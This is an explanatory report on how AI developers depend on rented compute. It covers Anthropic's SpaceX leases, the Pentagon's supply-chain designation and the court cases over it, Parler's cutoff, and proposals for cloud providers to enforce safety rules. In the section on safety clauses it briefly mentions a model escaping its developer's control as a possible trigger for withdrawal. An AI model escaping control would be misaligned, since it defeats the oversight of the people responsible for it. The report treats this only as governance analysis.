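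The developer also has to copy its models and data to another site:

transfer time = amount of data ÷ speed of the connection

A developer can move its models quickly. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 80 seconds. A saved copy of an unfinished training run might be 15 times as large and take 20 minutes, because it also records how the training software has been adjusting each number. Training data, logs and customers' files take far longer. A hundred petabytes (100,000 terabytes) would take about 93 days over the same connection, so the developer would miss its deadline unless it had several connections or already kept copies elsewhere.

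Engineers then test the model on the new chips and send it a small share of customers' requests before moving the rest. The developer erases its models and encryption keys from the old machines before the provider takes them back.

If the remaining chips can't meet demand, the developer has to ration access. It can tighten usage limits at busy hours, as Anthropic did in early 2026. It can also answer some requests with a smaller model or stop accepting new subscribers. Demand varies over the day, so a small shortage may affect users for only a few hours a day.

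### Training runs and customers

A developer that loses a training cluster without notice loses the work done since the last saved copy, usually no more than a few hours' worth. Its larger problem is finding another cluster:

delay = time to find and prepare a new cluster + days of training left × (old number of chips ÷ new number − 1)

If a provider cuts a developer off with 60 days left in a training run on 40,000 chips, and the developer needs 30 days to get 24,000 similar chips working, the rest of the run will take 100 days on the smaller cluster and the model will come out 70 days late. With 90 days' notice, the developer could have finished the run on the original chips.

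Losing chips that serve customers is more urgent. If 25,000 of the 30,000 serving chips became unavailable overnight, the developer could handle only a sixth of its normal demand until it switched research chips to serving customers. That might take hours if the research chips were of the same type and already had copies of the models, or weeks if the software needed changes.

| What the developer loses | With 90 days' notice | With no notice |
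|---|---|---|
| A training cluster | It may finish the run or move it, and its later models are delayed | It restarts from the last saved copy once it has another cluster |
| Chips that serve customers | It moves users to research chips, and few may notice | Most requests may fail at first, and customers may switch to a rival |

Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 for inference, so a sudden shutdown there would have affected its customers first.

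### Grounds for withdrawal

How much warning a developer gets depends largely on why the provider is withdrawing and which part of the contract it relies on.

| Ground | What the provider relies on | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A missed payment or a forbidden use | Often 30 days to fix the problem, but some clauses allow immediate suspension |
| The provider's own needs | A right to end the contract without giving a reason | The notice period |
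| Rivalry | The same right, or an alleged breach | The notice period, or less if the provider alleges a breach |
| Political pressure | Whichever clause fits | Depends on the clause |
| Government order | A clause on complying with the law | Possibly none |

A provider that can end a contract for any reason doesn't have to reveal its motive. SpaceX could end Anthropic's leases to help Grok, to please a politician or to make room for its own research, and the notice would read the same in each case. Motive matters more when the provider has to show a breach, since the developer can argue that the alleged breach is a pretext. Musk has also claimed a right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Hajdari notes in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* that nobody has confirmed that the contract includes this right.

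A developer with several providers is most at risk from a government order. If one provider cuts it off over a dispute, it can still use the others, but an order can apply to all of them on the same day.

### Parler and the Israeli military unit

Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. On 9 January it told Parler that it would suspend the site's hosting at the end of the next day, because Parler was not removing posts that encouraged violence. Amazon said it had been sending Parler examples of such posts for several weeks. It offered to preserve Parler's data so that Parler could move it.

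Parler was already offline when it sued on 11 January. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach and that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, a rival network and Amazon customer. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused an injunction on 21 January. A separate clause let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for forbidden content, and Parler had offered little evidence of a conspiracy. Parler had also conceded that money could compensate for much of its loss.

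Parler returned on 15 February with a smaller hosting company. Parler had avoided Amazon's proprietary software, so it was offline for five weeks mostly because other providers refused to host it. The case shows that a cloud provider can shut down a customer in little more than a day and that a court may allow it. But Parler needed only ordinary servers, and it was too small for its departure to matter to Amazon's revenue. An AI developer might find more providers willing to host it but have to wait longer for chips.

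Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit was slower and narrower. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that the intelligence group Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued its other work for the ministry.

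The Guardian reported that the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article. A single 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that much in about a week. The unit had seven weeks' warning, though Microsoft had not given formal notice. The episode shows that a provider can withdraw some services while leaving others running, and may enforce its rules even against a government customer. It is weak evidence of how a cutoff would affect an AI developer, because stored recordings are much easier to move than a workload that needs tens of thousands of chips.

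### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In February 2026 a dispute with the US government threatened Anthropic's computing capacity from several providers at once. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare it a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

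Anthropic refused again. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that, effective immediately, no company that does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He gave Anthropic's suppliers no transition period, although his own department would keep using Claude for up to six months while replacing it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

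Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the military, so the post, read literally, required them to stop selling Claude and renting capacity to Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested billions in Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes and called the move "attempted corporate murder", according to Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) that a ban on working with military contractors would be "a death blow". Both were responding to the post, because the department had not yet issued a formal decision.

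### What the law required

The formal decision was much narrower. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each based on a different law. The first law, section 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems and from equipment bought for them. It does not let him make defence contractors stop dealing with that supplier in their other business. The second, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department used it to keep Claude out of its own information systems and its contractors' work on them.

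The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Cloud providers therefore had to remove Claude from their military services. Claude was built into the Maven Smart System, an intelligence tool that runs on Amazon's cloud. But neither letter applied to Amazon's chip leases to Anthropic, because those leases don't supply Claude to the Pentagon.

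The Justice Department later accepted this narrower reading in court. Its lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). They conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, but would not agree to an order blocking it. The judge, Rita Lin, noted that the Department of War could enforce the ban without saying so, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

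### How the cloud providers responded

None of the three large cloud providers cut Anthropic off. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could remain available to every customer except the Pentagon, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. Google and Amazon had made similar statements by 6 March, according to The Hill's *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Google also said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, which would cover its leases. Amodei read the notice the same way, Fortune (2026) reported.

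Microsoft asked the California court to pause the designation for existing military contracts. It argued that it would otherwise have to "act immediately" to change products and contracts that included Claude, according to MLex's *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for restraining order against supply chain risk designation* (2026). Microsoft was defending its own business as much as Anthropic's, because it builds Claude into products it sells to the department.

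The companies had a strong financial reason to read the designation narrowly. By October Anthropic had promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which the three share with Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion. The government has more power over the companies than this comparison suggests, because it also buys office software and other services from them and can retaliate through regulation. In March the formal letters let the companies keep both customers, so their response doesn't show what they would do if a valid order forced them to give one up.

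Anthropic kept its computing capacity but lost sales. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A developer with fixed payments to its cloud providers would have had to make up any lost revenue from other sources.

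### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under section 4713.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
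| First ruling | 26 March: designation and both social-media orders blocked | 8 April: no pause while the case continued |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She found no basis to think that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to ban commercial dealings with Anthropic, which removed the direct threat to its computing capacity. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

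The D.C. Circuit majority read section 4713 to cover a company that openly limits what its product will do, even if the company means no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive acts, not the "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems but does not revive the ban on commercial activity.

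The ruling could also affect cloud providers directly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, warns that ordinary licence terms could now make a contractor a security risk. If Microsoft disabled a Pentagon office's services, as it did the Israeli unit's, the department might make the same argument against Microsoft.

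On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Appeals over both designations could last for years, according to a WIRED report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

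### What a court could do in time

A developer that expects to lose capacity needs a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until the court decides the case. To get one, it has to show that it will probably win and that without the injunction it would suffer harm that money can't repair. The court also considers the public interest and the harm the injunction would do to the other side.

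| Case | Time from filing to first ruling | Result | Time to main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler against Amazon | 10 days | Refused | None, as Parler dropped the case |
| Anthropic in California | 17 days | Granted | 171 days |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | 30 days | Refused | 200 days |

All three first rulings would have come within a 90-day notice period, but the two main rulings would not have. A developer cut off without notice would be offline for at least several days unless the court issued a temporary restraining order, which can take a day or two. Parler asked for one but didn't get it before the judge ruled.

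Going to court quickly doesn't help a developer with a weak case. The contract allows SpaceX to leave after the initial period if it gives proper notice, so Anthropic would have little to argue if SpaceX did that. Anthropic would have a much better case if SpaceX switched off the chips without notice. The free-speech argument that succeeded in California would not work against a provider acting on its own, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. If an official had pressured the provider, Anthropic could sue the official. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce a group's business partners to punish the group's speech.

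An injunction is also more useful for chips that are already running than for chips that are late, because a judge can order a provider to leave a data centre switched on but can't make an unfinished one work. Even under such an order, the provider might be slow to repair faults, and the developer would have to keep returning to court.

Damages usually come too late to stop a developer's customers from leaving, and they may be small. Amazon's standard agreement excludes lost profits and limits damages to the fees from the previous twelve months, although a developer as large as Anthropic presumably negotiates its own terms. A developer would be better protected by a contract that requires the provider to keep the chips running for a transition period while the two sides argue.

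### Musk's pledge not to cut Anthropic off

In July 2026 an X user wrote that Musk could "kill" Anthropic because it depended on SpaceX's data centres. Musk replied that he had been wrong about Anthropic, which he now called the leader in AI, and that "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly". The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* dates Musk's reply to 10 July, but the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) had already quoted it on the afternoon of 9 July.

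The claim that Musk could kill Anthropic was exaggerated. The contract didn't allow SpaceX to end the lease before November, and Anthropic could have switched chips from research to serving customers. A sudden shutdown in breach of contract could still have caused serious outages. Musk's promise lets SpaceX end the leases, as long as it does so gradually enough for Anthropic to find other capacity.

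The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX is a better reason than the post to believe him. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and reportedly paid SpaceX $5.0 billion. If a shutdown had destroyed all of Anthropic's sales, and SpaceX had won a quarter of them and kept 40 cents of each dollar, SpaceX would have gained about $1.7 billion, or about a third of the rent. SpaceX could do better by renting the chips to someone else at once, but the main benefit would then be the new tenant's rent, which it could also get by giving Anthropic notice.

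SpaceX also has to consider Google and Reflection AI. They already know that SpaceX can end leases with notice, so they would learn little if it ended Anthropic's that way. If it instead cut Anthropic off suddenly, in breach of contract, they would learn that the notice period offered no protection. They might then refuse to serve customers from SpaceX's sites, or demand much lower rents.

Musk supported his pledge with examples from his other companies, which eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) also quotes. Tesla opened its patents and its charging network to competitors, and SpaceX launches rival companies' satellites at its normal prices. The charging network and the launches are relevant because they sell rivals something they need, but both also earn money. Twitter, by contrast, disconnected independent apps such as Tweetbot without warning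 in January 2023, less than three months after Musk bought it, and changed its rules a week later to forbid them. Those apps competed with Twitter's own and brought it little or no income. Musk's companies therefore seem more reliable towards rivals that pay well, which is reassuring for Anthropic while its rent is high and other tenants are hard to find.

A promise on X is also much weaker than a contract. Anthropic would struggle to enforce it in court, and Musk could argue that any particular shutdown did not hurt Anthropic "badly". The no-cancellation periods that SpaceX accepted by October protect Anthropic better because it can sue if SpaceX breaks them, but they last only until early 2027.

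Neither the pledge nor the contract would protect Anthropic from a valid government order. SpaceX launches satellites for the Pentagon, so Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic would have applied to it. SpaceX signed its first lease with Anthropic about five weeks after the California court blocked the ban.

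## Supplying capacity on condition of safe conduct

Musk has also claimed a right to take capacity back on safety grounds, regardless of the price or notice period. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes his posts from May 2026. Musk wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, learning how they ensure Claude is "good for humanity", and was impressed. He said SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps" but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

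Musk therefore set different conditions for getting the chips and for keeping them. A company first has to take suitable precautions, which SpaceX can ask about before supplying it. After that, the company keeps the chips only if its AI does no harm, however careful the company has been. Musk did not say how serious the harm would have to be, or whether a crime that someone commits with Claude's help would count as an action by Claude.

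### Whether the contract contains the condition

Nobody outside the two companies knows whether the contract includes the condition. Euronews (2026) and Roytburg noted in May that it was missing from the press release, and SpaceX has not filed the agreements. Cape Fear Advisors quotes passages on termination from SpaceX's letter to the SEC and from Anthropic's S-1, which contain only the right to leave on 90 days' notice.

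Those passages are summaries, so they don't rule out a safety clause. But the no-cancellation periods that Anthropic described to investors would be worth little if SpaceX could take the chips back at any time under a condition that only it could interpret. The contract may well let SpaceX act against illegal or dangerous uses, but it probably doesn't contain a right as broad as the one Musk described.

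The question matters most until those periods end in early 2027. After that, SpaceX can end the lease without giving a reason, and a safety clause would only let it do so faster. Musk has also given a commercial reason for ending the lease. Three weeks after the safety posts, he said SpaceX might pull back if capacity became "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. If SpaceX complained about safety during a shortage, it would therefore be hard to tell whether safety was the real reason.

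### Acceptable-use policies

Cloud providers already set conditions on what their customers do. When customers sign up, they agree to an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses such as fraud, attacks on other computers, incitement to violence and child abuse material. Amazon cited its policy when it acted against Parler, and Microsoft cited its ban on mass surveillance when it acted against the Israeli military unit.

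These policies also contain vague phrases, but they are mostly more specific than Musk's condition. Providers publish them before any dispute and apply the same text to all their ordinary customers. The policies are part of the contract, so a court can decide what they mean. Musk's condition appeared in a post after the companies had signed, and Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

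An essay by sensemaker argues that the difference is more fundamental, because terms of service cover a customer's behaviour, not its product's output, and providers enforce them by removing particular content. Parler is a counterexample, since Amazon took down the whole site over its users' posts. The essay objects more convincingly that Musk's condition has no defined standard and no body to hear appeals.

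The word "harm" could be read very broadly or very narrowly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If creating such a risk counts as harm, Anthropic fails the test by its own account. If only actual damage counts, SpaceX could act only after the damage had begun. A usable clause would name the events that trigger it, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and the evidence needed to show that they happened.

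### Providers as enforcers of public rules

Some researchers want providers to enforce safety rules that governments have written. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that governments could use compute to see who is building powerful models, steer resources towards useful projects and enforce rules. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but large data centres are hard to conceal, their output is measurable, their owners can turn users away, and only a few companies make the chips.

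Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what this would mean for companies that rent capacity out. They compare providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and to banks, which have to look for money laundering. Apart from keeping models safe from theft, a provider would have several jobs in their scheme. Suppose a law requires a licence for very large training runs, and a developer orders 40,000 chips:

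| Role | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Identifying the customer | Checks who the developer is and who owns it |
| Keeping records | Logs how many chips the developer uses and for how long |
| Verifying claims | Compares the log with what the developer told the regulator |
| Enforcing the rule | Refuses or stops the run if the developer has no licence |

In this example, the regulator decides whether the model is safe when it grants the licence. The provider only checks facts, most of which it already has for billing. Heim and colleagues also want the rules to cover companies that use their own data centres, so SpaceX could not exempt Grok by calling it an internal project.

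They are less careful in their list of possible uses, which includes disabling AI systems whose activity is "undesirable, uncontrollable, or in violation of regulations". A provider could establish a violation by reading the regulation, but the word "undesirable" would give the provider as much discretion as Musk has claimed.

### What has become law

The United States came closest to adopting such a scheme in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a very powerful model. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rules took effect.

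| Measure | What it asked of providers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Identify customers able to train the largest models, keep records and be able to shut them down | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Work within a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
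| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Obtain licences before serving certain foreign companies on a large scale | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on the developers of large models, but it does not make data-centre companies check that developers comply.

The remote-access rule comes closest to putting the proposal into practice. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, said the aim was to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by using chips remotely in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country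 under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule applies to more than about 760 of them, a tiny fraction of the number at Colossus 1.

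To comply, a provider has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, measure how much compute it supplies and sometimes refuse to supply more. Those are most of the tasks Heim and colleagues had in mind. However, the rule depends on where a customer is based, so a Chinese company with excellent safety practices needs the same licence as a reckless one. An American developer such as Anthropic faces no check on its conduct under the rule.

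### Whether providers could enforce safety

Using cloud providers as safety enforcers is justified only if large-scale AI needs concentrated capacity, providers can detect the relevant use, withdrawing capacity reduces the harm, and the provider's judgement can be trusted.

Five companies now own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the requirement halved every year, a training run that needs 40,000 chips now would need 10,000 in two years and 1,250 in five. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run it on a small cluster. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Supporters of supervising large providers can answer that new abilities usually appear first in the largest models.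 If so, supervision would give governments time to prepare for a dangerous ability, but it would not permanently keep that ability from others.

Detection works well for size. A provider can estimate the amount of computation in a training run from

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at peak. If a developer runs 40,000 of them at 40 per cent of peak for 60 days, the total is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the 10²⁶ at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report. If the developer split the run equally between two unconnected providers, each would see only about 0.8 × 10²⁶. Splitting the run would slow training, and a regulator that collected both providers' records could add up the operations. The remote-access rule already counts linked data centres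 together.

The size of a training run is a poor measure of harm. A host can tell training from inference, but Heim and colleagues acknowledge that without access to a customer's code and data it can't yet confirm which data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let developers prove such things without revealing their secrets. Until then, a provider can enforce a rule about large training runs far better than one about harmful actions. At Colossus 1, which serves users, SpaceX would have difficulty telling a chemist's request from a poisoner's and would probably learn of any harm from the news.

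Withdrawal has a similar weakness when only one provider acts. If SpaceX took its chips back because Claude was causing harm, Anthropic would probably cut research first, delaying its next model but keeping Claude running on other providers' chips. That would help if the danger lay in the next model. Stopping the current one would require every provider to withdraw capacity at once, which in practice takes a government order. Even then, developers could move to countries without the rule, so Heim and colleagues consider multilateral adoption essential to their scheme.

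The hardest premise to defend is that the provider's judgement can be trusted. For a provider with its own models,

gain from stopping a tenant = value of the freed chips + profit from the tenant's delay − rent lost

A provider that considers only its own finances ignores harm to the public, so it may enforce the safety condition too leniently or too strictly. SpaceX has a strong reason to overlook harm while Anthropic pays it $3.1 billion a month and other tenants are scarce. If chips are in short supply and Grok or another customer could use them, SpaceX has a reason to conclude that Anthropic has caused harm.

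SpaceX's own record leaves the doubt unresolved. In early 2026, before SpaceX leased anything to Anthropic, Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as images of minors, according to Euronews. Regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations. Grok could have lost its chips under a strict reading of Musk's test, but nobody outside the company could apply the test.

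Musk approved Anthropic as a tenant three months after calling it "evil". His defenders could argue that this suggests he can judge a rival on evidence, though he also stood to gain $15 billion a year in rent. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than who was running it, because Musk "can change his mind".

Heim and colleagues recognise that close ties between providers and developers raise competition concerns. They expect their proposal to have a limited effect on competition, because it covers only the largest providers and customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This should reassure small companies more than Anthropic, whose main competitors are among those providers.

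### A demand to pause training

Suppose a provider rents 40,000 chips to a tenant that is training a new model. The tenant publishes a safety report saying that an early version gave unexpectedly good advice on making a dangerous virus. The provider, whose own model comes out in two months, tells the tenant to pause for three months or lose the chips.

The provider may be right, but its demand is weak evidence that it is. Suppose that 10 of every 100 training runs are dangerous enough to stop. If a careful judge objected to eight of those and to nine of the 90 safe runs, 8 of its 17 objections would be right, so an objection would raise the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 47 per cent. If a rival objected to the same eight but also to half of the safe runs, because it would benefit from a delay, 8 of its 53 objections would be right, and an objection would raise the probability only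 to 15 per cent.

The tenant also has trouble defending itself when the provider is a rival, because it might have to hand over test results, training methods or the unfinished model to show that its precautions are good enough. The provider would learn a great deal about a competing product even if it then withdrew the demand.

| Who demands the pause | What it could gain | Likely mistake | The tenant's remedy |
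|---|---|---|---|
| Provider with its own model | A weaker competitor, and perhaps the chips | Objecting too often | Sue under the contract or move |
| Neutral host | Almost nothing | Missing dangers it can't see | Sue under the contract or move |
| Independent auditor | Future work from satisfied clients | Being too lenient | Ask for a second audit |
| Regulator | Political credit | Acting too late or for political reasons | Appeal to a court |

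A neutral host, such as a neocloud that builds no models, has much less reason to invent a danger than a host that competes with its customers. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would still be paid during the pause, so money would hardly affect its decision. But it employs few people who could assess a virus risk, and it would rarely object to anything. Any objection it did raise would deserve attention, but the lack of one would be very little evidence of safety.

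An independent auditor could examine the model in confidence, so the tenant wouldn't have to reveal secrets to a competitor. But developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor whose findings stop a valuable training run may not get another contract. The auditor also can't switch the chips off, so it needs the host or a regulator to act on its findings.

A regulator can order the pause, apply the same test to the provider's own model and defend its reasons in court, and none of the others can do all three. But officials also have motives of their own, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. A system that makes providers obey safety orders quickly would also make them quick to obey bad ones. If Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had been lawful, the cloud providers would have had to enforce it.

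Several bodies could share the decision. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring more than one party to approve the riskiest training runs, much as some countries require more than one person to launch a nuclear weapon. An auditor could assess the danger, a regulator could decide whether to require a pause, and the host could carry it out. The rival could still put its knowledge to use by reporting concerns to the regulator, without having the power to act on them itself.

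In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He incorporated xAI the same month, and critics suspected that he wanted time to catch up. But the letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, so his own company would have had to pause too. A demand from SpaceX to Anthropic alone would place no such limit on Musk's own AI development.

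Even without a regulator, a contract could remove much of the conflict of interest by requiring the provider to apply the same test to its own models, refund the rent for the period of the pause and leave the chips idle. At the roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour that Anthropic first paid SpaceX, a three-month pause on 40,000 chips would cost the provider about $460 million. A provider willing to lose that much would be more believable than one that could give the chips to its own researchers the next day. It might still make a false claim if it valued delaying the tenant's model at more than $460 million, so the contract would also need an independent auditor to confirm the danger.

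## The leverage developers have over providers

A provider that threatens to take its chips back from a developer also risks losing the income from renting them. A developer that is important enough to the provider can use that risk to get a lower price or better terms than other customers, an ability economists call buyer power. The developers most likely to have buyer power are anchor customers, which are so large that the provider's revenue or borrowing depends on them.

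Size alone doesn't give a customer this power. It depends on how well the provider would do without the customer. Leaving aside the running costs that an empty site saves,

lowest rent worth accepting = new tenant's rent × (months left − months empty) ÷ months left

Suppose a tenant pays $100 million a month and has three years left. If the tenant left in a weak market, the site might stand empty for six months and then earn $80 million a month, so the provider would do better to keep the tenant at any rent above $67 million. In a shortage, the provider might find a new tenant within a month at $110 million. Its lowest acceptable rent would be $107 million, more than the tenant already pays, so the tenant has no buyer power however large it is.

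The customer must also have spending it can withhold. Anthropic can't withhold the $121.3 billion it owes Google under a take-or-pay contract. It can only threaten to place its next order elsewhere, which is still a serious threat because Anthropic is growing so fast.

Some suppliers have given developers shares, or rights to buy them, in return for large orders. OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave's stock with its first contract in March 2025. That October, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. Anthropic appears to have similar arrangements. Cape Fear Advisors found a warrant (a right to buy shares), valued at $1.128 billion, from an unnamed lessor.

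AMD also promised in July 2026 to invest up to $5.0 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal to supply it with chips. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, AMD and six other suppliers bought $26.0 billion of them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. These purchases are weaker evidence of Anthropic's leverage, because the suppliers paid the same $83 a share as the public and may have bought the shares only as an investment.

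### SpaceX's reliance on Anthropic

SpaceX reported that 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from one buyer of computing power, which it called Customer B. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond. The Chinese news article *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* (Yang Chen 杨宸, 2026) reports that the only other customer above 10 per cent, probably several US government agencies counted together, supplied 16.6 per cent.

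SpaceX's AI division depends on Anthropic much more than the company as a whole does. Customer B's $5.03 billion was about two thirds of the division's revenue in the third quarter, the first in which the division made a profit. Anthropic's share of the whole company's revenue is also likely to rise. Customer B paid about $1.68 billion a month in that quarter, and Anthropic's rent at full delivery is about $3.1 billion a month. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, Anthropic would supply about 49 per cent of the company's revenue, or around 43 per cent once Google is also paying its full fee.

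Cape Fear Advisors report that in June SpaceX told the SEC its business was not substantially dependent on Anthropic, partly because either side could leave their agreement. That argument has become harder to accept because Customer B supplied 19.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue that quarter. The right to leave is also a weak reason, since it protects SpaceX from being stuck with a price that is too low but not from losing the customer.

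SpaceX could still survive Anthropic's departure better than most providers. It earned about $7.0 billion in the third quarter from businesses other than AI, and new tenants have been easy to find so far. Anthropic therefore has modest leverage over SpaceX during a shortage, but would have considerable leverage if demand for chips weakened after the no-cancellation periods end in early 2027.

Anthropic's importance to its other suppliers varies widely. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each contract with the supplier's revenue. Anthropic's contract with Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue, and those with Akamai and Broadcom are each worth about 39 per cent of the supplier's revenue. The hyperscalers depend on Anthropic far less, with contracts worth 4.1 per cent of revenue at Alphabet, 2.1 per cent at Microsoft and 1.5 per cent at Amazon. Amazon has a different reason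 to want Anthropic to do well, because it valued its Anthropic investments at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud.

### Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI

Oracle has a five-year, $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). Dubitsky (2026) calculates in *AI Patient Zero* that OpenAI accounts for about 45 per cent of the $664 billion that customers have committed to pay Oracle. The contract averages $60 billion a year, while Parekh puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in July at just over $40 billion. Oracle therefore relies on OpenAI to keep growing or to keep raising money.

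Investors have become noticeably more worried about Oracle. The credit-rating agency S&P cut its rating in July to BBB-, one step above junk. By 12 November insurance against an Oracle default cost about $3 a year for every $100 of debt, up from less than 60 cents a year earlier. A rough way to read such a price is

yearly chance of default = cost of insurance ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

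If lenders expected to lose 60 per cent in a default, the price would imply a 5 per cent chance of default each year. Insurers probably expect a lower chance than that, because the price also includes a charge for bearing the risk. Dubitsky thinks Oracle deserves a rating six steps lower, but he is strongly bearish on the company and has argued since 2025 that it was heading for junk status.

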